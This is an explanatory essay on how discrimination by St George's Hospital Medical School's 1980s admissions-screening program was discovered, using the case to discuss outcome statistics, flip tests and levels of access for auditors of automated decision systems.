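# How bias in early automated admissions systems was discovered, and what auditors can learn from it

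## What automated admissions screening is and how bias in it can be seen

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program from 1982 to 1986 to decide which applicants to interview. The program gave worse scores to women and to people from ethnic minorities, whatever their academic record. Two lecturers at the school reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality (CRE), which enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The CRE found the school guilty of discrimination, as the British Medical Journal (BMJ) reported in its editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988).

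In automated admissions screening, a program scores, ranks or sorts applicants before anyone reads their files, or replaces that reading entirely. Its main attraction is that it saves staff time. St George's also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how its admissions staff worked. But a consistent program can still be biased, because it can apply the same unfair rule to every applicant.

### The stages of selection

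Selection usually has five stages: application, shortlisting, interview, offer and entry. British applicants sent a single form to the central body that handled university applications, called UCCA until the early 1990s and UCAS since. Each university then drew up a shortlist, interviewed the people on it (some universities skipped the interviews) and made its offers, often conditional on exam grades.

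Entry differs from the other stages because the applicant has a say in it. An applicant with two offers chooses between the universities, as the psychologist Chris McManus pointed out in a report to Britain's medical schools, *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997* (1998). Other applicants lose their place because they miss their grades. Figures on entrants therefore reflect applicants' choices and exam results as well as the university's decisions, so figures on offers are a better guide to what the university did.

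St George's rejected most of its applicants at shortlisting, the stage the program handled. According to the BMJ editorial, the school had 150 places a year and about 12 applicants for each, interviewed about a quarter of them, and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed. That works out at about 1,800 applicants, 450 interviews and 315 offers. The editorial estimated that up to 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

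A program can enter this process in several ways. The simplest is to apply fixed weights. Staff decide which items on the form count and how much, and the program adds them up:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here each x is an item, such as an exam grade, and each w is the weight staff have given it. The university interviews everyone whose score S falls on the right side of a cut-off. If such a program is biased, the bias lies in a number somebody wrote down or in the choice of items.

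Other programs copy past decisions. The designer adjusts the program until its output matches what human selectors decided about earlier applicants. St George's built its program this way. Such a program can penalize women without anyone intending it. If past selectors rejected women more often than men with the same grades, the program matches their decisions most closely when it takes points off for being a woman. Close agreement with the selectors then also means that the program has closely reproduced their prejudices, even though it looks like proof that the program works.

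A program may also add or subtract points after examiners finish marking and before the university ranks the candidates. An applicant who sees only the final result cannot tell that the marks were adjusted.

### Disadvantage, discrimination and proxies

McManus used the word *disadvantage* only when a group of applicants had a lower chance of selection than another after the analyst accounted for measured qualifications. A group that is selected less often because its grades are lower is not disadvantaged in this sense. The word describes an outcome, not its cause or anyone's attitudes.

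*Discrimination* is a legal term with two main forms. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of sex, race or another legally protected characteristic. Under the *Race Relations Act 1976*, which applied throughout the St George's case, the test was less favourable treatment "on racial grounds". The Equality Act 2010 replaced those words with "because of" without changing the legal meaning, according to the government's *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010).

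Indirect discrimination means using a criterion that affects one group more than another and that its user cannot justify. Under the 1976 Act, it occurred when someone applied the same requirement to everyone but a considerably smaller proportion of one racial group could meet it, the user could not show that it was justifiable irrespective of race, and a person who could not meet it suffered as a result. For both direct and indirect discrimination, the Act required a comparison of like with like, so a rejected applicant with poor grades could not cite a successful applicant with good grades as evidence of discrimination.

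McManus gave an example from British school exams. Pupils sit GCSEs at about 16 and A-levels at about 18. Applicants from ethnic minorities tended to have lower GCSE grades than white applicants who went on to get the same A-level results, so a medical school that relied on GCSEs would reject more ethnic minority applicants. If GCSE grades help to predict how students will perform, the school can defend the practice. If they add nothing to what A-levels predict, the practice could amount to indirect discrimination, even though the school applies the same rule to everyone.

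The form of discrimination matters because a university may be able to justify a criterion with unequal effects, but generally cannot justify direct discrimination. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) stress this difference in European Union law and argue that direct discrimination may cover more algorithmic decisions than lawyers have tended to assume.

The admissions cases repeatedly involve a *proxy*, a recorded item that stands in for a characteristic nobody recorded. The UCCA form had no question about race, so St George's deduced it from surname and place of birth. A rule like this can be direct discrimination in law even if it never mentions race. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* give the example of an employer who rejects a white man because his African-sounding name makes the employer think he is black, and they class this as direct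 race discrimination. Human selectors seem to have used surnames in much the same way. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995), a study of a national cohort of 6,901 medical school applicants, traced much of the disadvantage faced by ethnic minority applicants to their surnames.

Proxies are a particular problem in programs that copy past decisions. Removing the item for race or sex leaves in place the items that correlate with it, such as birthplace or school, and matching the program to past decisions can shift the removed item's weight onto them. The program may then penalize applicants for their birthplace or school, even though no one chose that penalty.

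McManus separated three tasks that people often confuse: describing a disadvantage, explaining it and justifying it. Suppose an auditor finds that non-white applicants receive fewer offers than white applicants with the same A-level results. This finding describes a disadvantage, and the auditor might explain it by showing that the school relies on teachers' predictions of A-level grades, made before the exams. That explanation may be entirely correct, but whether the school ought to rely on such predictions is a separate question, partly legal and partly moral. McManus doubted that it should, because teachers consistently predict grades that are too high and their predictions add nothing to the real grades as a guide to performance at medical school.

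Medical schools objected that figures like his left out motivation, interviews and much else that selectors weigh. McManus accepted that unmeasured differences might exist, but answered that a school would struggle to justify a disadvantage by qualities it had never measured systematically or never shown to predict good performance. He also rejected arguments from group averages. Women doctors communicate better on average than men, but a school that cares about communication should test each applicant for it, because the average doesn't show how well any individual communicates. The same reasoning applies to any program that gives weight to an applicant's sex, even if the weight is statistically accurate.

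### Three kinds of access

An auditor may be a regulator, a researcher, a journalist or a staff member with doubts. What they can establish depends on what they have access to.

| Access | What the auditor has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Records of who applied, with what qualifications, and whom the university selected | Whether a group is disadvantaged, and by how much | The cause, and often the stage |
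| Query access | A way to enter cases and read the output | Whether changing one item changes the score | How many real applicants lost out, and why the rule exists |
| Inside access | Code or weights, training data, documents and logs | How the system came about, who knew what and, in a simple program, the rule itself | What a complex model does in practice, unless the auditor can also run it |

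Outcome data cover the whole process, including human decisions, but they are useless without data on the *applicant pool*, meaning everyone who applied. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and the BMJ editorial noted that St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most of its London rivals. Anyone who looked only at the students would have thought St George's was one of the fairer schools. The UCAS files that McManus analysed covered about 19,000 applicants and nearly 93,000 applications, but they recorded only the arrival of each application and any offer, not who got an interview. He wrote that his study could not on its own establish discrimination.

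An auditor who can query a screening program can run a *flip test*, changing only an applicant's recorded sex or ethnic origin and checking whether the score changes. Joe Collier, one of the two St George's lecturers, did something similar when he found a colleague using the school's program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), he recalls asking for one applicant to be entered first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score went from 19, good enough for an interview, to 37, a rejection. Because he changed both sex and ethnic origin, the result did not separate their effects, but it left little doubt that the program penalised at least one of them. If an auditor cannot query the program, the nearest substitute is a *paired test*, in which the auditor submits matched applications that differ in one signal, such as the name, and compares the outcomes.

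Researchers disagree about how much such tests can reveal. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat query access (also called "black-box" access) as the minimum for any meaningful audit, and compare it to crash-testing a car. The auditor tests the system that applicants will face, can try cases that have not yet arisen, and need not learn trade secrets. They concede that it reveals nothing about the developers' intentions or working methods. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, are more sceptical, because the results depend on which cases the auditor thinks to try, and a developer who knows the test in advance can tune the system to pass it. In admissions, an auditor who changes only the applicant's stated sex will miss a penalty attached to another item that appears mostly on women's forms.

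Recent experiments suggest that each side is right about a different task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and measured how well an automated auditor could estimate the gap between two groups in each model's predictions. Allowing more queries generally reduced the error far more than showing the auditor the model's inner workings. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's output. They then simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other case. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at catching the substitution, but auditors did better when they could see more of the model's inner workings. Each model had only five inputs, so the pattern is more likely than the exact numbers to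 carry over to a real admissions system. The pattern implies that query access is enough to measure a gap only if the auditor can trust that the answers come from the system in use.

Casper and colleagues divide inside access into access to the system itself and access to surrounding material such as source code, training data and documentation. For a short program of the 1980s, reading the code could be enough to establish bias. McManus called discrimination at St George's "readily proven" because the selection process existed as code. A modern model is harder to read because its weights are unlabelled numbers. Its training data may show that past selectors were biased, but Cen and Alur warn that the same data can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor also has to test the finished model.

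Documents can show what nobody could learn from the model alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists material that auditors of leading AI companies might ask for, including internal descriptions of procedures and responsibilities, and correspondence in which outsiders raised concerns. At St George's, an internal memo recorded that a junior staff member had objected to the program two years before Collier saw it. Few people have access to all of this evidence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not emerge in controlled tests.

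### Four dates

*Time to discovery* is the time from a system's first use to when someone able to act on the bias learned of it. Accounts of these cases often give a single year for "the discovery", which may refer to any of several events. It helps to distinguish the dates of first use, first internal warning, discovery by someone able to act, and official finding.

According to Collier, St George's introduced the program in 1982. William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns in 1984, but his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential so that Collier would not hear of it. Collier discovered the bias in November 1986 and wrote to the CRE the next day with his colleague Aggrey Burke. The CRE published its official finding in 1988. Discovery therefore took about four years, or two if measured to Evans's warning and six if measured to the CRE's finding. The starting date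 is a little uncertain because, according to the BMJ editorial, the program agreed closely with the selectors by 1979 and did all the initial selection by 1982, so it may have been in partial use between those dates.

Whether Evans's manager counts as "someone able to act" is a matter of judgement. The manager presumably could have taken the warning further but chose to suppress it, so the date that matters here is when somebody did act. The delays before and after the warning had different causes. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. A flip test at that point might have prevented the first two years of delay. No test would have shortened the next two years, because Evans ran the program as part of his job and already knew what it did, but had no way to report it to anyone other than his manager.

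## How St George's built a program to copy its selectors, 1979 to 1982

Geoffrey Franglen was vice-dean of St George's and one of the assessors who read its application forms. In the 1970s he began writing a program to do the first reading, when the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time. He also hoped that every applicant would get the same treatment, whichever assessor would otherwise have read the form.

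Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote a program to imitate them. He compared its output with the selection panel's gradings and kept changing the program until the two matched closely. No account mentions any comparison with how students later performed at the school, so a close match meant only that the program chose the people the panel would have chosen.

In 1979 the program and the panel both graded the year's applicants, and their results matched 90 to 95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the panel in the initial selection, and by 1982 it was doing all of that work.

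### What went into the score

Because the UCCA form did not record race, the school inferred it from surname and place of birth, according to the BMJ editorial. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), an article on race in British universities, adds "other indications" without naming them. The school classified applicants as Caucasian or non-Caucasian, and this label went into the score along with the applicant's sex.

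Accounts differ on whether the program or a member of staff applied the label. IEEE Spectrum reported that the program did. But when Collier came across the program in 1986, he saw an administrator answering on-screen questions about the applicant's gender and ethnicity. This suggests that staff judged an applicant's race from the name and birthplace and typed it in. Either method would have made mistakes. A black applicant born in London with an English surname would probably have counted as Caucasian.

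The published accounts give only two of the weights. IEEE Spectrum reported that an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. The program must have added these points, because a high score at St George's was a bad one, although the article describes them as taken off. Together they make 18, the same gap Collier saw when an applicant's score went from 19 to 37. The match supports both accounts, though it rests on one applicant.

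The phrase "on average" is puzzling because a simple weighted sum would give every woman the same penalty. The penalty may have depended on something else on the form, or Franglen may have changed it over the years. He told Collier in 1986 that the program "used to be worse", so he had probably changed something.

Neither the BMJ editorial nor the later accounts give the weight for exam grades, the cut-off for an interview or a full list of the items that counted. Without the weight for grades, we cannot tell whether 15 points was worth one A-level grade or several. *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem* (Buckley, 2016) retells the story as the AI researcher Margaret Boden told it in 2010, and adds that the program marked down applicants with working-class postcodes. The BMJ editorial does not mention postcodes, so this detail needs better evidence.

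### Was it machine learning?

Many later writers describe the program in machine-learning terms. Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study for the Council of Europe, calls the school's old admission files the program's "training data". Boing Boing's *algorithms in college admissions could make discrimination worse* (2025) and the Eticas Foundation both describe the program as trained on past admissions. Buckley writes that it "had learnt to discriminate". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* classes it as an AI system.

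According to the BMJ editorial, the program was "written after careful analysis" of the staff's choices and then modified. This suggests that a person did the analysis and made the changes, whereas in machine learning people supply examples and an automatic procedure finds the patterns and sets the weights. The process described in the editorial is closer to building an expert system, a type of program that researchers worked on heavily in the 1970s and 1980s. Human experts had to supply the knowledge for such systems, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains.

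According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen told colleagues that the rules on names and birthplaces came from data on earlier admissions, so he may have used a statistical method to calculate some of the weights. But neither the BMJ editorial nor Collier describes a program that adjusted itself.

The retellings are right that the main danger is an algorithm inheriting the prejudices of earlier decision makers. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) warns of the same problem. It can happen whether a person or an automatic procedure sets the weights. GRADE, a later admissions model at the University of Texas, was also trained on past decisions and carried the same risk.

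At St George's, somebody had to decide that race would count, find a way to infer it from a form that left it out, and give it a number. Saying that the program "learnt" to discriminate obscures the responsibility of the people who made those choices. An investigator could ask who made them and why. A trained model can pick up a penalty that nobody chose or noticed, so there may be nobody to ask, and the auditor has to find the penalty by testing.

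### Why the agreement check could not find the bias

Two sources describe the 1979 result differently. The BMJ editorial reports a "90-95% correlation" with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the program and the panel agreed 90 to 95% of the time. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, whereas agreement is the share of decisions that match.

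If 2,000 people apply, the round figure in the BMJ editorial, and the panel and the program each choose 500 for interview, then 90 to 95% agreement means they disagree on 100 to 200 applicants. If the figure was really a correlation, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, 0.90 to 0.95 would leave roughly 160 to 230 disagreements. A program that rejected everybody would agree with the panel on 75% of applicants, so 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

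An estimated up to 60 applicants a year lost an interview because of their sex or race, which is up to 3% of the 2,000 decisions. Whether the panel and the program would disagree about those 60 depends on what the panel would have decided. The table gives three possibilities, assuming that the two have no other reason to disagree. Each disagreement over one of the 60 creates a second, because there are only 500 interviews and somebody else must gain or lose a place.

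| What happens to the 60 applicants | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The panel refuses them and so does the program | 0 | 100% |
| The panel would interview them but the program refuses them | 120 | 94% |
| The panel refuses them but a fair program interviews them | 120 | 94% |

The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* (2020) pointed out that the program owed part of its accuracy to mimicking the panel's prejudices. A program that copies the panel's prejudice in full scores 100%, while a fair program scores 94%, so anyone adjusting the program to match a prejudiced panel would have a reason to prefer the biased version. A program that adds a prejudice of its own also scores 94%, which is within the range St George's reported.

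The school could have sorted the cases where the program and the panel disagreed by sex and ethnic origin. If the program had added a prejudice, women and ethnic minority applicants would have been unusually common among those only the program refused. But this check would not have exposed a prejudice copied from the panel, because the panel and the program would have refused the same people. To find that, the school needed a standard other than the panel's decisions. It could have compared interview rates for applicants with the same grades, or run a flip test.

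Younge reported that 37% of non-Caucasian entrants got in through clearing, the scheme that fills empty places after exam results come out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many non-Caucasian students had exam grades that satisfied the school even though they had not secured a place there by the normal route. This suggests that the first selection underrated them, but does not prove it, because some may originally have preferred another school, and the figures do not show how many the program had refused.

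The check was also poorly suited to the aim of making selection more consistent. If two assessors would have graded the same form differently, a consistent program has to disagree with one of them. Some of the disagreements in 1979 may therefore have been the inconsistencies Franglen wanted to remove, while others may have been new mistakes, and a single percentage cannot separate the two. No account says how often two assessors agreed with each other, which would help in interpreting the result. It is also unclear whether Franglen ran the trial on forms he had already used to adjust the program. If he did, the result probably overstated how well the program would match the panel on new applicants.

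### Did the program add new bias?

The BMJ editorial concluded from the close match that the program had added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". A CRE spokesperson took the same view in February 1988, in a newspaper report that Buckley quotes, and saw no reason to think that selectors at St George's were more discriminatory than those elsewhere. Collier also blames the attitudes of the staff whose decisions the program copied. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Computers which magnify our prejudices* (2013) claims instead that the program "exacerbated" discrimination, but it cites only the same BMJ editorial.

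Franglen set out to copy the panel, so the program's bias very likely came from the panel. The penalties for race and sex presumably stayed in because they improved the match. But a close match does not rule out bias added by the program. As the table shows, a program that wrongly refused 60 people whom the panel would have interviewed could still have passed. Measuring any added bias would require comparing the program's gradings with the panel's in the 1979 trial, split by sex and ethnic origin. None of the accounts reports such a comparison, so the size of any added bias is unknown.

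Designing a program to match the people it copies can make it more biased than they are. Boing Boing repeats an example from the writer Laura Douglas, in which women make up 80% of the people in kitchens in a set of pictures. A program built only to guess each person's sex correctly as often as possible may label everyone in a kitchen a woman, which raises the share from 80% to 100%.

The same thing could happen in admissions. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have identical, borderline records, and a panel interviews 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A program that treats identical forms identically must interview all or none of the men, and all or none of the women. It agrees with the panel most often, in 60% of these cases, if it interviews all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. There is no evidence on whether this happened at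 St George's, and it would have affected only applicants near the cut-off.

Even if the program refused no more women and ethnic minority applicants than the panel had, it probably refused different ones. Suppose that two out of ten assessors marked down applicants with foreign names. If one assessor read each form, such an applicant would have a four in five chance of a fair reading. A program adjusted to match the panel as a whole would penalise all of these applicants, though perhaps less than the two assessors did. The strongest would still get an interview, but those near the cut-off would lose theirs, with no chance of reaching a more sympathetic reader. By 1982 no assessor was reading the forms at this stage, so nobody could make an exception for an unusual applicant.

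A selection panel's attitudes and habits may change as its members do, but a program keeps the same weights until somebody edits them. Once the panel had stopped grading applicants at this stage, the school had no new human decisions to compare with the program's, so it could not have noticed if the program had become harsher than its staff would have been. Staff were also unlikely to ask for changes because, according to IEEE Spectrum, many regarded the program as unquestionable.

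It made little legal difference whether the bias was new. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, reviewing Barocas and Selbst's article in Jotwell in 2014, found the "no new bias" line alarming. He argued that when a pattern seems to emerge from data by itself, it is hard under American employment law to identify anyone who has done wrong. St George's was an easier case because its program contained an explicit penalty for race. That was less favourable treatment on racial grounds, the test in the Race Relations Act, even if the program had copied the penalty from the panel. The penalty was also much easier to prove than an assessor's habit, because an assessor could give another reason for rejecting an applicant, while anyone with access to the program could run a flip test.

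## What outside statistics could and could not show, 1984 to 1986

After St George's began using its program for initial selection, the only way left to notice a problem was to look at who became a medical student and who didn't. Two pairs of researchers published figures on this between 1984 and 1986. Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, compared the students at London's medical schools. Chris McManus and Peter Richards, of St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London, followed a group of applicants. Both studies raised serious doubts about selection, but neither could have led anyone to the program.

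### Counting names on examination lists

According to *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, a local newspaper column about Burke (Gulliver, 2019), Collier and Burke had noticed how few ethnic minority students there were at St George's and at other schools they knew. They took the names of students sitting their final examinations in June 1982, 1983 and 1984 at 11 London medical schools. They classed each name as European or as African, Asian or Arabic, and counted doubtful names as European. They also checked photographs where they could. The journal *Medical Education* published their paper in 1986.

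Westminster Medical School had the lowest share of non-European names, at 5%, and St George's had 12%. The Royal Free had the highest, which Gulliver gives as 14% and other accounts of the study give as 16%. Gulliver's column also gives the lowest share as 6%, at Guy's and St Thomas's, which conflicts with the 5% that the BMJ editorial reports for Westminster. That is a reason to be wary of his 14%, but it doesn't prove the figure wrong. On either figure, the Royal Free's share was about three times Westminster's.

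Counting doubtful names as European could only lower the count of ethnic minority students, so their true share was probably higher than reported. Some people also cannot be identified by surname. Burke, who was born in Jamaica, would have been counted as European unless his photograph showed otherwise. This probably made little difference to the totals. When applicants stated their own ethnic origin in 1991, McManus and colleagues found that only 3.0% were black, compared with 23.6% who were Asian.

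Collier and Burke also found that the share of women varied between schools. They concluded that the schools were probably discriminating by both race and sex when they chose students. As Collier recalls it, the article accused several of London's other medical schools, and he knew nothing then about the program at his own.

Later accounts put the conclusion more strongly. Gulliver writes that discrimination was the only possible explanation. City St George's, the university that now includes the school, says in *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych* that the paper showed "clear evidence" of discrimination. The figures cannot support either statement, because they describe only the people who got in.

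### The missing applicants

Collier and Burke had found that some schools had fewer women and ethnic minority students than others, and inferred that those schools were discriminating. McManus objected in his 1998 report that this inference works only if women and ethnic minorities made up similar proportions of the applicants to every school. Nobody had tested that assumption, and McManus considered it false.

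Two invented schools show how much depends on it. Each has 1,200 applicants for 100 places, or 12 per place, as at St George's.

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority applicants | 300 (25%) | 60 (5%) |
| Ethnic minority entrants | 12 (12%) | 5 (5%) |
| Minority applicants who got in | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Other applicants who got in | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Minority rate divided by the rate for others | 0.41 | 1.00 |

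School A admits ethnic minority applicants at 0.41 times the rate of other applicants, while School B admits both groups at the same rate. An examination list would still make School A look fairer to minority applicants, because its share of ethnic minority students is more than twice School B's.

In general, if *a* is the minority share of applicants and *e* the minority share of entrants, the ratio of the two selection rates is

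r = e(1 − a) / a(1 − e)

Collier and Burke knew *e* for each school but not *a*, so the ratio could have been almost anything. Suppose minorities made up 20% of applicants at St George's and 9% at Westminster. Both schools would then have admitted minority applicants at a little over half the rate of others, and the difference in *e*, 12% at St George's and 5% at Westminster, would reflect only who had applied.

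There are good reasons to expect such differences. McManus and colleagues report that university applicants from ethnic minorities were more likely to apply to local institutions and to have resat examinations. McManus also found that in 1996 and 1997, 30% of the Royal Free's applicants had resat examinations, compared with 6% at King's College, another London school. If the Royal Free already attracted many such applicants in the late 1970s, that may partly explain its high share of non-European names. But these figures come from well over a decade later, so they show only that London schools can have very different applicant pools.

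Even the right applicant figures would not have been enough to show *disadvantage* as McManus defined it. Comparing applicants with the same grades might narrow the gap at School A, or widen it if the minority applicants were better qualified than the rest.

The objection is correct, but Collier and Burke had little chance of getting the data needed to address it. The UCCA form had no question about race, and the BMJ editorial described the ethnic minority share of applicants as "unobtainable" even in 1988. A researcher could have estimated it from applicants' surnames, but only with access to the forms, which required each school's cooperation. Collier and Burke were lecturers at only one of the eleven schools.

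Their study was still worth doing. McManus and colleagues accept that the differences between schools were statistically significant, so chance alone was unlikely to explain them. A threefold difference between medical schools in the same city needed an explanation, and a school that attributed it to its applicants would need to show who had applied. The study therefore gave schools a strong reason to collect applicant data, although it was weak evidence that any particular school had discriminated. The CRE later recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form.

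### Following applicants from St Mary's

McManus and Richards studied about 1,300 people who applied to St Mary's for entry in 1981. Applicants could apply to six medical schools at the time, and the researchers tracked the outcome at every school each person had chosen, so the study covered selection nationally even though the sample came from one school. They published it in 1984 as a general audit of admissions. After a published request, they reanalysed the data by surname and reported the results in a letter to the BMJ in January 1985. Their study was sounder than Collier and Burke's and was in print before it.

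Of these applicants, 11.2% had non-European surnames. McManus and colleagues report that they were less likely to be accepted than applicants with European surnames, even after the analysis allowed for academic qualifications. Differences in where people applied could explain less of this result than of Collier and Burke's, because the study began with applicants and included those who were not accepted. *Skewed selection needs rethink*, a 1995 article by McManus and his colleagues in Times Higher Education, called this study and its successor the first statistically sound evidence that ethnic minority applicants did worse than equally qualified white ones. They were judging their own work, but the description seems fair if the comparison is with a count of students.

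A surname is a poor guide to a person's ethnic origin, but it was one of the few clues on a UCCA form, so sorting applicants by surname was a sensible way to check whether selectors were judging them by name. People also tend to agree on how to sort surnames. In the 1991 study, two raters gave the same answer for 93.7% of them. That study counted a name as non-European if either rater thought it was, whereas Collier and Burke put doubtful names in the European group, so percentages from the two projects are not strictly comparable.

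McManus and Richards did not conclude that the schools were discriminating. In a letter to the BMJ, *Prejudice against doctors and students from ethnic minorities* (Richards and McManus, 1987), they explained that St Mary's shortlisted applicants on academic ability, interests and community service. Applicants with non-European surnames scored lower on interests and community service, so the school interviewed fewer of them. According to the letter, these lower scores "entirely explained" why those applicants were less likely to win a place at any school they had applied to.

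This explanation is weaker than it sounds. Somebody had to judge each applicant's interests and community service, presumably from a form with a name at the top. If that person gave less credit for the same activities when the name was foreign, the scores would already reflect the prejudice. An analysis that adjusted for those scores would then hide a disadvantage that still affected selection.

The scores also accounted for applicants' results at other schools, where selectors presumably made their own assessments. This supports Richards and McManus, because selectors in different places may have been responding to real differences in what applicants wrote on their forms. But selectors who shared a prejudice would have produced the same pattern, and the study could not distinguish between these possibilities. An experiment that gave selectors the same form under different names could have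 done so.

Even if the difference in interests was real, rejecting applicants because of it could have been indirect discrimination unless the school could justify the criterion. In their letter, Richards and McManus defended such criteria, arguing that applicants wanted selectors to look beyond examination grades. They added that they could not answer for other schools. Data from later cohorts led McManus to take discrimination much more seriously as an explanation.

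### Why St George's looked good

St George's had the second-highest share of non-European names reported by either the BMJ editorial or Gulliver, while its program was penalising applicants for having them. Both facts can be true mainly because they concern different students. A British medical degree normally takes five years, so students who sat finals between 1982 and 1984 had mostly entered between 1977 and 1979. The program was still on trial in 1979, so it had chosen few, and possibly none, of the students in Collier and Burke's count.

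Timing does not explain everything, because the program copied earlier selectors. If they were already marking down applicants with foreign names, the 12% is what remained after they did so. St George's may also have attracted an unusually large number of ethnic minority applicants, like School A in the example.

The nearest available figure for the ethnic minority share of applicants is 11.2%, from the St Mary's study. If St George's had the same share, the formula gives a ratio of 1.08, which would mean the school admitted ethnic minority applicants at a slightly higher rate than others. Westminster's ratio would be 0.42 on the same assumption. If the share at St George's was 20%, however, its ratio would be 0.55. A modest error in the applicant share can therefore change whether a school appears to favour ethnic minority applicants or disadvantage them.

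Later stages of admission may also have raised the share of ethnic minority students. In the 1991 study, McManus and colleagues found that non-white applicants who received an offer were more likely than white ones to end up with a place. If this was already true in the late 1970s, a school could make few offers to ethnic minority applicants and still admit a fair number of them. Younge reported that over a third of St George's non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, which could have had a similar effect by admitting people whom the first selection had rejected.

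The BMJ editorial drew a different lesson from the 12%, calling it "more worrying than reassuring" because, if St George's was discriminating, schools with fewer ethnic minority students might be discriminating more. The worry was reasonable, but it relies on the same assumption that McManus criticised, that the schools had similar applicants. The editorial also noted that the percentage of students is hard to interpret without the percentage of applicants. Westminster might have discriminated much more than St George's, or it might have received few applications from people with non-European names.

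### Why the figures could not reveal the program

Examination lists were always years behind admissions. The first students the program screened without the panel probably entered around October 1982 and would have sat their finals in June 1987. Collier had already discovered the program by then, so even a count repeated every summer would have come too late.

The St Mary's study was more up to date but too small to examine one school closely. About 145 of its 1,300 applicants had non-European surnames. Together they could make about 730 applications to schools other than St Mary's, or around 27 per school if spread evenly over the 27 others that existed in 1991. St George's probably received more, because people applying to one London school may well have chosen others nearby, but the number would still have been too small to distinguish a moderate penalty from chance.

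A national average can also hide discrimination at a single school. McManus and colleagues report that neither the 1981 study nor the later study of applicants for 1986 entry found evidence of discrimination against women. Yet St George's used a program that penalised women when choosing its 1986 entrants. One school's penalty had too little effect on the national figures to be detected, particularly if women did as well as men elsewhere.

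Better figures would have helped with some of these problems. With the grades, surnames and admission decisions for everyone who applied to St George's, a researcher could have found that women and ethnic minority applicants were less likely to get in than others with the same grades. With interview records, the researcher could have traced this to the first stage of selection. But prejudiced assessors reading forms by hand would have produced much the same pattern as a program that copied them. Because the program had matched the panel so closely in 1979, the figures may not even have changed noticeably when it took over.

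Outcome data could have given someone good reason to ask St George's how it chose its interviewees, but the answer had to come from inside the school. Collier learned it in November 1986, when he happened to see a colleague using the program.

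## How staff exposed the St George's program, 1982 to 1988

Several people at St George's knew what the program did well before Joe Collier saw it in November 1986. Collier wrote the fullest account of them 34 years later, in 2020, and he had good reason to feel bitter about the school. The BMJ editorial of March 1988 supports the outline of his story but does not mention the committee that approved the program, his letters to the dean or the test he ran, so those details depend on his memory.

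### The committee and the administrator

Collier doesn't report who sat on the senior committee that approved the program, or what its members looked at. They may have seen only how closely the program matched the selection panel in the trial, and never asked what went into the score. In that case, the committee needed better information. Or they may have read the penalties for race and sex and found them acceptable, in which case the committee needed different members.

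Given attitudes at the time, the members could plausibly have seen the penalties and approved. The BMJ editorial condemned St George's, but it also listed the risk that women doctors would want time off for their families among some "unpopular but valid points". It recommended better childcare and argued that the health service could not do without them. If a leading medical journal could print that concern while condemning discrimination, a committee meeting some years earlier could have seen a small penalty for women without alarm.

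Collier relies on a confidential internal memo for his account of how William Evans's warning was suppressed in 1984. According to the memo, Evans's line manager wanted the matter kept from Collier because of Collier's known interest in racial questions, and did not think he "would have taken the right actions". Other accounts agree that Evans told a superior and that nothing came of it, but the year and the reason for the suppression come from Collier.

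A memo is better evidence than a memory, though Collier gives no date for this one. The words "would have taken" refer to something that never happened, which suggests that the memo dates from after the exposure. It may therefore record how the manager later explained himself. Even so, few people would invent such an unflattering explanation. The manager expected Collier to object, so he must have known there were grounds for objection.

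### The number on the application forms

When applicants came for interview, Collier saw a handwritten number on each of their forms. He gathered that this score had decided who got an interview. Before November 1986 he wrote four letters to the dean, Richard West, asking how the school selected students. He received one reply, which did not address his concerns. West also told him in a corridor that he would not understand the computer program and that the school was keeping everything under close review.

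By then Collier knew the program existed and could see its scores for applicants who reached an interview, but he did not know how it calculated them from the application form.

In principle, Collier could have worked out from the forms how the program scored applicants. If the score was a fixed weighted sum of ten items, eleven suitably varied forms would have been enough to find all ten weights and any constant the program added. More crudely, he could have compared the scores of a white man and an Asian woman with nearly identical records. It would not have mattered that he saw only successful applicants' forms, because the program applied the same penalties to them as to those it rejected.

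In practice he would have had to guess which items counted and compare many forms. Collier does not suggest that anyone tried this. But other interviewers presumably saw the same numbers, so they had part of the evidence on paper for years.

### One applicant, two scores

The breakthrough came by chance when Collier walked past an open office door, saw Evans using the program, and was invited in. Evans was halfway through an application and, at Collier's request, ran the flip test on it. Changing the applicant from a Caucasian man to a non-Caucasian woman raised the score from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant a rejection.

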